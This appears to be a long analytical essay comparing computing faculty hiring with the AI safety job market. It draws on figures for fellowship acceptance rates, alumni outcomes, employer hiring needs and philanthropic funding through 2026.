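Many PhDs still have to wait for the best academic jobs. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that 38% of new assistant professors in 2025 came from recent postdocs and 34% from other universities, while only 17% had just finished a PhD. Someone who wants a computing professorship may therefore need to accept a few years of low pay.

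Hiring in computing also departs from the tournament model, because departments leave professorships empty despite a large supply of PhDs. The median department graduates about 0.45 PhDs per tenure-track professor each year, or nine over a 20-year career, but departments filled only 303 of the 388 assistant professor posts they advertised in 2025, leaving 22% empty. When departments explained why posts of any kind had stayed open, 46% said candidates had turned down their offers and 21% said they had not found anyone who met their goals. In a simple tournament, the runner-up would get the post if the first choice declined. Here, the runners-up may have accepted other jobs by then, or the department may have preferred to wait for someone better.

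Good industry jobs can also draw more people into the PhD if employers require or prefer the degree. In the 63 departments for which the Computing Research Association has complete records from 2020 to 2025, the number of computer science doctorates grew by 50.6%. The share of computing PhDs going into industry hardly changed, from 60.4% to 61.4%, so companies seem to have hired roughly 50% more of them. Universities could not have absorbed that growth alone. Industry jobs seem to act like the consolation prize in the lottery contest.

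The same jobs could leave universities short of teachers, but only 7.5% of faculty departures in computing in 2025 were to industry, while 39% were retirements and 38% were moves to other academic jobs. Excluding moves between academic jobs, which do not reduce the total number of teachers, about one in eight departures was to industry. The loss could still be serious if it is concentrated among a few AI specialists, as in Gofman and Jin's study. These figures also leave out people who turned down a faculty job or never applied for one. Judging by the rejected offers, this group may matter more than the professors who quit.

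Some PhDs who leave academia later return. In 2025, 55 of 414 new faculty hires (13%) came from industry, but most of those 55 took jobs off the tenure track. Company researchers may therefore find it easier to return as teachers than as research professors, although the data do not include how many tried.

### The job market in 2025 and 2026

The share of new computing PhDs going into industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025, based on the same 63 departments. Academia's share peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and fell to 33.1% in 2025. Graduates may have gone into academia because companies were hiring less. The latest figures are for people who graduated in the 2024–25 academic year, so they don't cover the class of 2026.

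Universities have become a less certain alternative. The number of tenure-track computing professors fell at every rank in 2025, by 6.6% for assistant professors, 1.1% for associate professors and 5.4% for full professors. It was the first year since at least 2020 in which all three fell. Departments still expected to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later. Higher Ed Dive reports that the number of tenure-track faculty across all subjects at US colleges rose 7% in 2025, so the decline may be specific to computing, although the two figures come from different surveys.

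The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* shows that new enrollment in computer science PhDs also fell, by 15% in 2025. Tighter budgets and visa problems are more plausible causes than a loss of interest, because applications had risen since 2022, by 88% from abroad and 44% domestically. Departments seem to have taken fewer students while more people wanted to come, whereas in the cobweb model enrollment falls because students stay away when jobs are scarce. If enrollment stays low, there will be fewer new PhDs in the early 2030s.

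Government jobs became much scarcer in 2025. According to the Daily Beast, *Science* analyzed 14 research-heavy federal agencies and found that departures of people with science and engineering PhDs outnumbered hires by eleven to one, a net loss of 4,224 people. This matters little for computing, where only 2.9% of new PhDs go into government, but biologists may have lost a common alternative to university research and may now face more competition from former government scientists.

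People without a PhD have had a harder time in computing. Cengage Group's *Computer Science Grads Facing a Lack of Entry-Level Jobs* (September 2025) cited Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing 6.1% unemployment among recent computer science graduates, compared with 4.8% among recent graduates overall. A new college graduate may therefore lack the strong outside options of someone with a PhD in machine learning, even if they studied the same subject. For someone deciding whether to spend a year trying to enter AI safety, an experienced researcher's salary could be a very misleading guide to what they would earn if they stopped.

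## Applications, places and outcomes in AI safety fellowships

No government agency tracks people who train for AI safety the way the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics tracks PhDs. Most records come from the fellowship programs, which count their applicants more carefully than they track their alumni. A few individuals have also tried to count the people in the field independently.

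### Acceptance rates since 2022

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, its first session with open applications. In the summer of 2025, it accepted 4.3% of everyone who started an application and about 7% of those who completed every stage. For the summer of 2026, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection, counts 126 offers among 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. Those applicants had all completed an application, so the 5.7% is best compared with the 7% from 2025, and a place probably became harder to get.

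Two other parts of the analysis, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, provide enough data for a rough series across cohorts. The table gives the number of fellows whom mentors rated, except for summer 2026, where it gives the number of offers.

| MATS session | Completed applications | Fellows | Fellows per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
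| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 95 | 8.0 |
| Early 2025 | 878 | 76 | 8.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 106 | 7.3 |
| Early 2026 | 1,296 | 93 | 7.2 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 | 5.7 |

Most of the fall since 2022 had therefore happened by summer 2024. Applications grew by 87% over the next two years, and places grew by about a third.

Other programs are at least as selective. Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, puts its own acceptance rate at about 3% and that of similar programs at 1% to 5%. It had 15 places in 2024 and 38 in 2025. If it accepted 3% of applicants in both years, applications rose from 500 to almost 1,300. One rough guess from inside the field is that acceptance rates have hardly changed in two years because places have grown along with interest. The MATS figures fit that guess fairly well until 2026. New programs have added places too, and Anthropic has taken more than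 200 people into its fellowship since early 2025.

For its early 2025 session, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together asked for 223 fellows when it expected to take 80. MATS says more people want to be mentors than it can support, so its own capacity limited the number of places, not a shortage of willing mentors. Good mentors may still be scarce, since MATS turns most volunteers away and accepted only 27% of them for early 2026.

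In the summer of 2026, an automated first screen passed 90% of applicants, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or an interview and ranked 189, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. The people on the waiting list were good enough for at least one research group but got no place in the first round of offers, as one would expect in a tournament. It is less clear why no mentor ranked the other 615 people. Mentors may have thought them below standard, or may have seen no point in ranking more people than they could take.

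Some programs use a fixed standard for admission. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) who has worked with ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, says that a program with room for 25 people might accept only 15 of its 100 applicants because only those 15 meet its bar. Several fellowships also leave places unfilled. Acceptance rates at these programs depend on how many applicants meet the bar, so adding places would not help those who fall below it.

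### From applications to people

When people apply to several programs, the share who get a place somewhere can be much higher than each program's acceptance rate. If 2,000 people all apply to the same five programs, and each program has 100 places, each accepts 5% of its applicants. If nobody takes two places, 500 people get one, which is 25% of the applicants.

The 25% figure depends on programs filling declined places. If all five made offers to the same 100 people and left the declined places empty, only 5% of applicants would get in. Waiting lists bring the figure closer to 25%, and so does disagreement between selection panels, because one panel may favor applicants whom another rejects.

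The same arithmetic gives rough odds for AI safety fellowships as a whole. Weronika Żurek, whom Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If programs accept 3% of applications on average, the midpoint of 2,250 places implies 75,000 applications. These would come from 15,000 people if each sent five applications, or 7,500 if each sent ten, so between 15% and 30% of applicants would get a place. Nobody appears to have published the number of individual applicants, so the true share who get a place could lie outside this range.

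Applying to fellowships takes time, though much of the material can be reused. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on MATS alone: 4 on the general application, 13 on applications to individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. MATS did not make an offer, but yeedrag still recommends putting effort into the general application because other fellowships ask similar questions.

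These hours suggest that applicants spend more time in total than the earlier assumption of five hours per application implied. If everyone in the summer of 2026 had worked at yeedrag's pace, spending 4 hours at first, 15 more if they reached the mentors and 3 more if they were invited to a test or interview, applicants would have spent about 22,400 hours. That is around 180 hours per offer, compared with about 480 hours of work in a twelve-week fellowship. Some programs have tried to reduce the time applicants spend. Pivotal says its main form should now take most people less than an hour, with another 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

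An average rate is also a poor guide to one person's chances. At MATS in 2026, 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical track got offers, compared with 3.8% in policy and strategy and 2.2% in computing infrastructure, although applicants could choose several tracks. According to the MATS analysis, repeat applicants did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. Their applications may have improved, or weaker applicants may not have tried again.

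### Fellows and the size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time in AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy. The same author estimated a total of 400 for 2022, including 300 in technical research. By these estimates, the total grew by about 40% a year and technical research by about 26%. The number of people finishing fellowships in 2026 is more than twice the 2025 estimate for the field.

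The figure of 1,100 is probably too low. The author estimated the staff of organizations that focus on AI safety, using web searches and an AI research tool. This leaves out academics who spend only part of their time on safety. One reader objected that the analysis missed dozens of organizations, and the author agreed to add those the reader had named. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people" when researchers at large AI companies and universities are included. The page also gives a slower growth rate for the narrower count, 25% a year. There appears to be no full count for 2026, although some people who run fellowships spoke that spring of a few thousand researchers.

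As with professorships, openings in AI safety come from growth and departures:

newcomers = current size × (growth rate + exit rate)

Nobody has measured the exit rate in AI safety, so the next table uses an assumed rate of 10% a year, close to the 11% that Boothby and colleagues found among publishing researchers in the United States. It applies this rate to field sizes of 1,100 and 3,000 people and compares the number leaving each year with 2,250 new fellows.

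| Size of field | Growth | Newcomers absorbed | Fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 25% | 385 | 5.8 |
| 1,100 | 40% | 550 | 4.1 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 1,050 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 | 40% | 1,500 | 1.5 |

American universities produce about eight engineering PhDs for each faculty opening, and between three and five across all subjects. AI safety could therefore be about as crowded as academia or much less so, depending mostly on which count of the field is right, but also on how fast the field grows. If a field of 1,100 grew by only 10% a year, it would absorb 220 newcomers, and there would be ten fellows for every opening, a worse ratio than in engineering.

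This comparison is rough and could understate or overstate the competition for openings. Some openings go to experienced people who never did a fellowship, and if half of them did, the ratios in the table would double. But many fellows have a degree to finish or a job to return to, so they would not look for an opening right away. Others stay on in their program. Pivotal, for example, offers up to six months of further funding for strong projects, and about 90% of extensions were accepted in its latest session. A fellow who does not find a safety job has usually lost months, far less than the ten years a PhD graduate may have spent trying unsuccessfully to become a professor.

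### What happens to alumni

The alumni figures look much better than these ratios suggest. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Christopher Clay reached a similar figure in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, using 647 profiles of participants in nine fellowships. If 80% of 2,250 fellows found safety jobs in a single year, a field of 1,100 people that lost 10% of its workforce would have to grow by about 150% that year.

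Part of the explanation is that the 80% describes earlier fellows. In another notice, MATS limits the figure to people who graduated before 2025. MATS had trained 446 people by the time it advertised its summer 2026 session, about 180 of them in the two sessions of 2025, so at most around 260 had finished before then. If 80% of them stayed, that is about 210 people, whom the field could absorb fairly easily because it added some 700 people between 2022 and 2025. The fellows of 2026 are a much larger group, and only about a tenth of them are at MATS. SPAR, which is remote and part-time and pays no stipend, took about 300 people in a single round in 2025. There is little reason to expect the same placement rate from every program.

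The definition of a safety job is also loose. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*, this combined 49% who had a job or internship with 29% doing independent research. An independent researcher on a six-month grant is working in AI safety but does not have a permanent job. Other cases are hard to classify. One of the three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Clay had no formal definition of a safety job. He produced his 80% figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment, and describes it as a direction rather than a conclusion.

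A more recent survey, to which 123 MATS alumni chose to respond in 2025, is even less clear. A table in the unsigned analysis shows about 95% of them working at an AI safety organization, but the written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The same table shows about 80% at a leading AI company, so evidently the categories overlap or some of the entries are wrong.

Missing alumni could change the result more than definitions could. Clay included only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. If he found half and 80% of those work in AI safety, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If the missing half work in the field half as often as those he found, the share is 60%. People who have left AI safety have less reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profile, which would bias the figure upward. Some senior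 people may also have removed theirs, perhaps to get fewer messages from strangers, which would bias it downward.

Clay also found that 11.1% of the people in his data did another fellowship afterwards. This is consistent with the 80% figure because the two groups could be separate, or could overlap, since someone in a second fellowship may also count as working in AI safety. The pattern varies between programs.

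| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Some fellows seem to be moving up an informal ladder, with ERA nearer the bottom and MATS nearer the top. Clay thinks it is inefficient for so many people to do more than one program when the programs are meant to lead straight to jobs. Others compare repeat fellowships to the several internships a student might do before graduating. A commenter on Clay's article suggests that a fellow might also enter a second program mainly because it pays. That would look more like a scientist taking another postdoc for lack of a job. The data do not include fellows' reasons for repeating. They also understate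 how many people will eventually repeat, because Clay included current participants, who have not had time to start another program. People who applied unsuccessfully for a second fellowship do not appear in the data.

### What alumni would have done otherwise

Even an accurate count of alumni working in AI safety would not show what a fellowship added. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety training programs and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs, a technical program, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and Talos, a governance program, reports 58 of 83, or 70%. Neither program has published an impact report.

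Fellowships select people who already want to work in AI safety, many of whom might have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of the MATS alumni in one survey would have joined without a stipend. She also asks whether a fellow's employer could have hired someone equally good, which no comparison of applicants can answer. If so, the fellowship changed who got the job without adding a researcher to the field.

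A member of MATS's leadership replied that the program exists mainly to get people into the field faster. He thought the strongest applicants would take a full-time safety job instead if they had an offer. He cited an alumni survey in which 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that comparing participants with rejected applicants could measure this too, by recording how long each group took to find a first job.

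Several people in the discussion favored choosing one session's fellows at random from the good applicants. The MATS leader objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and that weaker selection could do lasting harm if advanced AI is only a few years away. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but not to a study of past applicants, which would not affect who gets a place. A better objection to that study is that most of a program's value may come from a few outstanding fellows, who would be left out of a comparison between applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed.

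### Whether MATS fellows have become better or worse

One experienced critic in the field argues the typical MATS fellow has become worse with each recent session. He says half of fellows finish the program unable to explain why AI might threaten human existence, and that they have little interest in strategy. In his view, MATS increasingly attracts and rewards people who want well-paid machine learning jobs. MATS's leaders believe fellows have improved, citing mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores that they say have risen consistently. They also reject his claim about half of fellows.

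The two sides partly disagree about what makes a good fellow. MATS has moved from theoretical research toward experiments, and more of its mentors want people who can carry out machine learning research well. The critic suspects ratings have risen because of this change in mentors. MATS's leaders largely accept that description but see the change as an improvement, since many good mentors think strategic judgment can be learned on the job. The critic replies that an organization hiring junior staff may want people with these research skills even if the field most needs future leaders.

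MATS's own ratings do not clearly support either side. The analysis averages the four scores, each out of ten, that mentors give every fellow.

| MATS session | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Early 2025 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Early 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

Ratings have neither risen nor fallen steadily, since the latest session has the highest ratings and the one before it had the lowest average. The mentors and rating forms changed between sessions, and mentors may rate fellows relative to one another, which would keep the average near 7 even if everyone improved. The critic's complaint is specifically about knowledge of AI safety and commitment, and an average of four scores could hide changes in either. Coding scores barely predict mentor ratings among fellows, so their rise is weak evidence of better research.

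MATS's low acceptance rate doesn't settle the matter either. If a program with 100 places and 1,000 applicants receives another 1,000 applications from people it would never admit, its acceptance rate falls from 10% to 5% and the same 100 people get in. The critic adds that tougher competition gives applicants more reason to tailor themselves to the selection process. Applicants' credentials did improve for a time, with the share holding doctorates rising from 20% in the summer of 2024 to 28% in early 2026. The analysis gives only 8% for the summer of 2026, but its education categories for that session add up to just 75%, so the drop may come from a change in how degrees were recorded.

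Another researcher who mentors MATS fellows thinks concern about existential risk is the wrong thing to look for. He prefers people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, but he saw few signs of this in the projects at a recent MATS poster session. Three months is too short for most deep research, and a fellow who needs a job or an extension afterwards benefits more from a finished paper than from time spent thinking. For his latest group, he chose people who seemed comfortable spending the whole program without producing anything an employer could easily judge.

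## How AI safety hiring differs from faculty hiring

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS held 23 interviews to find out what AI safety organizations look for when they hire. Most interviewees were founders, hiring managers, or leaders of teams and programs. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders.

### Scarce supervisors

According to the interviewees, technical organizations have plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, so more funding does not automatically create more positions. Many organizations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own research questions. Teams at some large organizations could have taken on more people, but internal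 headcount limits prevented it.

A bad hire wastes supervisors' scarce time, so employers rely on people who have seen the candidate work. They gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, than to degrees, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Fellowships matter partly because they give a known researcher several months to observe someone.

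Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four to five times as many people. Employers also suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation for each departing fellow. That might help fellows with few contacts, but it would not remove the halo effect that may distort MATS mentors' ratings.

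MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field and held few interviews about governance. It describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and rarely indicates how many interviewees held a given view. It also has an interest in the findings, since it trains people for these employers and ends its report by inviting donations. But the main finding is more believable because a program that trains juniors gains little by reporting that employers cannot absorb them.

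AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), an unsigned count of job advertisements, also found few openings for beginners. On June 17, 2026, eight AI safety organizations were advertising 69 posts. Only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title such as director or chief of staff. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so more than 6% of the posts may have been open to beginners.

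Counting openings on a single day also exaggerates the share of posts that are hard to fill. Suppose organizations hire 12 juniors and 12 seniors a year, and each junior post stays open for one month and each senior post for six. On an average day, one junior post and six senior posts are open, so juniors account for one in seven of the openings counted, although they get half the jobs.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently, and that experience from another field or a few impressive projects could be enough. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is more encouraging. Several of the leaders surveyed said that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough for posts outside technical research. MATS asked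 mainly about technical work, which may explain much of the difference. Barnes was writing for 80,000 Hours, which recruits for the field, and BlueDot recommends its own course to readers.

### Junior work and automation

The people MATS interviewed expected organizations to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of it. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and they were moving toward AI agents that write entire software features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and someone later had to rewrite it.

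Automation could make a beginner less useful even if the beginner is just as capable. Suppose a beginner takes up five hours of a senior researcher's week and does work that would take the senior researcher twelve hours, saving seven. If AI tools let the senior researcher do the same work in three hours, supervising the beginner takes two hours a week more than it saves. Beginners can use the tools too, so they would remain worth hiring if their output grew enough. The interviewees' experience with junior engineers suggests that this doesn't always happen.

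MATS had held 31 similar interviews in early 2024. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments within an existing line of research, connectors create new lines, and amplifiers manage projects and help others work. In late 2025, employers still mostly wanted iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments.

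These are forecasts by people who were hiring at the time, and MATS has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. If the forecasts are right, employers may also make the shortage of supervisors worse. An organization can avoid training beginners by hiring people others have trained, but if every organization does this, there will be fewer senior researchers to hire later.

### The two markets compared

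The table compares faculty jobs in the United States with jobs in AI safety. The figures for AI safety are rough.

| Feature | Faculty | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | About 375,000 tenured and tenure-track professors in all subjects outside medicine | Between 1,100 and a few thousand people |
| Growth | About 1.3% a year in science and engineering, 1995–2010 | About 40% a year, 2022–2025 |
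| Job security | Tenure after about six years | No tenure |
| Who pays | Universities for professors, often federal grants for trainees | Philanthropists, AI companies and governments |
| Who gains from junior labor | Professors, whose laboratories depend on it | Mentors whose fellows are paid by a program; employers, if juniors need little supervision |
| Length of training | About six years for a PhD, often followed by a postdoc | Often a few months, after a degree or a technical job |
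| Main signals | Publications, PhD department and references | Work with the employer or a trusted colleague |
| Concentration of funders | Hundreds of universities and several federal agencies | Coefficient Giving probably directs over half of the philanthropic money |
| Pay of winners | Secure, but often lower than in industry | High at AI companies, lower at nonprofits |
| Pay of losers | Low in a postdoc, often high in industry | High for experienced engineers, uncertain for new graduates |
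| Work outside research | Teaching and administration, often done by professors | Separate jobs in operations, policy and grantmaking |

AI safety's fast growth creates openings that academic science lacks, but most of them would disappear if growth stopped. In the earlier university example with 1,000 posts, 33 of the 46 yearly openings come from departures, so openings would fall by 28% without growth. In AI safety, the 550 yearly openings estimated earlier for a field of 1,100 people would fall by 80%, to 110. People in AI safety jobs are also less secure than tenured professors, because an organization may close or a company may change its priorities.

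Professors recruit trainees partly because their laboratories need cheap labor. AI safety employers seem reluctant to take on beginners, so the same motive cannot explain most of the crowding there. But mentors in fellowship programs may share it. Prospective MATS mentors have asked for far more fellows than the program could take. A researcher may want several months of help from someone whom a program selects and pays, even if they would not hire that person permanently.

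Pay also works differently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the average computer science PhD stipend at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. According to BlueDot, small safety nonprofits cannot match the pay of large technology companies either, so they look for people who care about more than money. An experienced engineer who fails to get a nonprofit job may therefore earn more than the person who got it, so the prize spread in money can be negative. The engineer mainly loses the chance to do the work.

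### How shortage and surplus coexist

A field can have too many junior researchers and too few senior ones because junior researchers cannot quickly become senior. It can also have too many candidates for one kind of job and too few for another, because the jobs need different skills. The leaders in Barnes's survey had the most trouble finding people who would make great chiefs of staff, had policy experience, spoke Mandarin, or combined European citizenship with knowledge of AI.

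Research managers are scarce too. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, the job requires some familiarity with the research and experience managing people, and most people drawn to the field would rather do research themselves. A good manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so former project managers and executive coaches could do the job. Senior executives are also in short supply.

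For non-research jobs, recruiters report that often no more than five of several hundred applicants meet the basic requirements. This can happen even if each requirement is common. Suppose 300 people apply, and a fifth are competent at the job, a fifth know enough about AI safety, and a fifth are strongly committed to its goals. If these qualities are unrelated, only two or three applicants have all three. If the employer is willing to teach new staff about AI safety, 12 applicants qualify.

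Several people who run AI safety organizations think a competent senior professional can learn enough of this knowledge for most operations and management jobs in weeks, but one experienced organizer in the field doubts that this is possible without much individual mentoring. The shortage also varies by employer. The leader of one small research organization, who had filled its last operations post through a personal recommendation, said that operations hiring was not a serious problem there.

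A surplus of machine learning researchers in Berkeley does little to fill policy jobs. The people MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates do not know how governments make decisions, and that people learn this mostly by working in government. Some government posts are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance or particular degrees. Policy jobs also require living near capitals such as Washington and Brussels.

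The shortage of supervisors could shrink faster than the shortage of professorships. Suppose 200 senior researchers each supervise two beginners at a time and training takes two years. They train 200 people a year. If half of these stay and become supervisors, the number of supervisors grows by 50% in the first year. Newly trained researchers add to the competition for a university's fixed number of posts, but in a field that can pay for more people, they can also help to train the next group. This works only if funding grows, employers take on beginners, and the new supervisors do not leave for jobs in which they train nobody.

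### Programs designed for researchers

In spring 2026, organizers of AI safety programs counted more than 20 research fellowships with more than 2,000 fellows, but only about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with about 300 fellows. Critics argue that this imbalance wastes talent. Research fellowships give people contacts and show their commitment to the field, so employers later choose fellows for jobs in management, advocacy and operations too. Someone who would be excellent at such work but only good at research may never get into the field.

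The loss depends on how closely the two kinds of skill are related. Suppose a program admits the best 5% of applicants by research skill, which has a 0.3 correlation with management skill. If both skills are normally distributed, the people admitted would average 0.62 standard deviations above the mean in management skill, around the 73rd percentile. If the program could measure management skill perfectly and admitted the best 5% by that instead, they would average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, around the 98th percentile.

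An experienced hiring manager replied that if he had to choose between a former researcher and a manager with a business degree, he would take the researcher. He had taught researchers to manage people adequately, but he could not teach a manager enough of the technical subject to decide which projects mattered. A former government mathematician agreed, having seen non-technical staff at one organization give up a mathematics course. The hiring manager also doubted that employers care as much about proof of commitment as the critics believe. His argument for hiring researchers is strongest for jobs that involve choosing research projects and has little bearing on running an office, raising money or dealing with the press.

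Beginners are also riskier in operations than in research. A weak research project mostly wastes the researcher's and mentor's time, while a badly run payroll or event can harm a whole organization. This may explain why few organizations offer junior operations placements. Some programs have started to respond. The Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 people who want to run projects or organizations, began in June 2026. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated in November, lists two programs that grew out of the residency, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a Washington course for technical people moving into policy. The map also lists a new Anthropic residency for established technical leaders. These programs take people with experience, so they could ease the shortages without creating many places for beginners.

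### The call for more organizations

The surplus of junior researchers is not new. Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that existing organizations could not grow fast enough to employ everyone who could contribute. He guessed that there were twice as many people who could do useful work within a month as there were places, and up to 20 times as many if he included those who would need half a year and good mentoring. He had no solid method for these numbers, and admitted that having just started an organization made him biased.

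Hobbhahn proposed that funders give small groups between $100,000 and $300,000 per person to try research for about a year. He argued that little would be lost if a group failed, because many of its members would otherwise not be working in AI safety. One objection was that the real limit was the supply of mentors. He replied that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that some of the best potential mentors worked at large companies where they trained few newcomers. Another objection is that a handful of exceptional people do most of the important work. Hobbhahn answered that nobody can reliably pick them in advance, and that they accomplish more with a team.

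Some readers disagreed with him about the risks. One thought that more independent organizations would bring more conflict and leaks of dangerous information, and preferred new teams within existing organizations. Funders were also short of senior people. Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied that her employer wanted to spend more on AI safety but that she was the only person there working mainly on technical grants. She said she held new organizations with inexperienced founders to a higher standard than grants for individual training, because such organizations often led to complications.

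Since then, several incubators have begun helping people start AI safety organizations, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tripled its technical AI safety team in about a year. Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, but the estimated number of people in it rose less than threefold between 2022 and 2025. Training programs also grew, and employers still described a surplus of juniors in late 2025. New organizations may have reduced that surplus but left it large, because each one also needs leaders and supervisors.

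### Hiring and money in late 2026

AI companies can enlarge their safety teams without hiring anyone from outside. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It had already moved dozens of others. If all of the 100-plus employees counted as safety researchers, they would equal at least a sixth of the estimated 600 technical researchers in the whole field in 2025.

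This fits what MATS heard a year earlier. AI companies fill most jobs that involve building safety measures into products from their own engineering staff, who already know the company's systems. Fellows have a better chance at research jobs. The transfers could help fellows indirectly if the transferred engineers become supervisors, but those engineers may need time to learn safety work themselves.

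Some companies do recruit outsiders with unusual expertise. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was looking for analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A background in weapons policy or biology is probably more useful for these jobs than a machine learning fellowship. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues for more investigative journalists, expert critics and advocates outside the companies who can hold them to account. Research programs do not usually train people for that work.

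Philanthropic money may soon grow much faster than the number of people who can spend it well. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the initial price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The gifts could go to many causes, including global health and animal welfare, so nobody knows how much AI safety will receive.

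The amount also depends on the share price. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. At the lower value, the founders' pledge is worth about $97 billion. If safety organizations came to depend on these gifts, a fall in one company's shares could reduce hiring across the field.

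One grantmaker estimates that between 30 and 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants, giving out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people give out $300 million, each handles almost $7 million. At that rate, giving out another $1 billion a year would require 150 more grantmakers, unless grants became much larger. Foundations often hire junior people for this work, partly because experienced researchers and managers are needed elsewhere. Critics worry that these junior grantmakers know too little about the policy campaigns they fund. One grantmaker answers that even experienced campaigners learn little about which of their actions worked.

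### Academia's faults outside academia

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slow journals and institutional burdens of universities but may have created similar problems. Many of them live and work in a few neighborhoods of the San Francisco Bay Area and London, depend on a small circle of donors, and publish mainly for one another. Coefficient Giving, the largest of those donors, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

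Hiring through trusted contacts is efficient when supervision is scarce, but it favors people already in the field's social networks. Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger. Faculty hiring has a similar bias toward graduates of prestigious departments. AI safety hiring is more open to newcomers, who can earn a reference in a three-month fellowship if they are admitted to one, whereas a PhD takes years.

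Company secrecy can make references even more important, because a researcher whose best work stays inside a company has little else to show an outside employer. A former OpenAI employee described a large internal review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything that might embarrass the company. He said researchers avoided some projects because they expected trouble getting permission to publish.

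A small group of funders and employers can also push many beginners into the same specialty. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model's behavior from its internal workings, attracted many trainees. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complained that some newcomers were rediscovering existing methods because they took little part in established academic conferences. Google DeepMind later scaled back some of its work in the area. A fellow who chose the specialty because it offered many mentors and grants may have to retrain if other employers do the same.

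## Short-term grants for independent AI safety researchers

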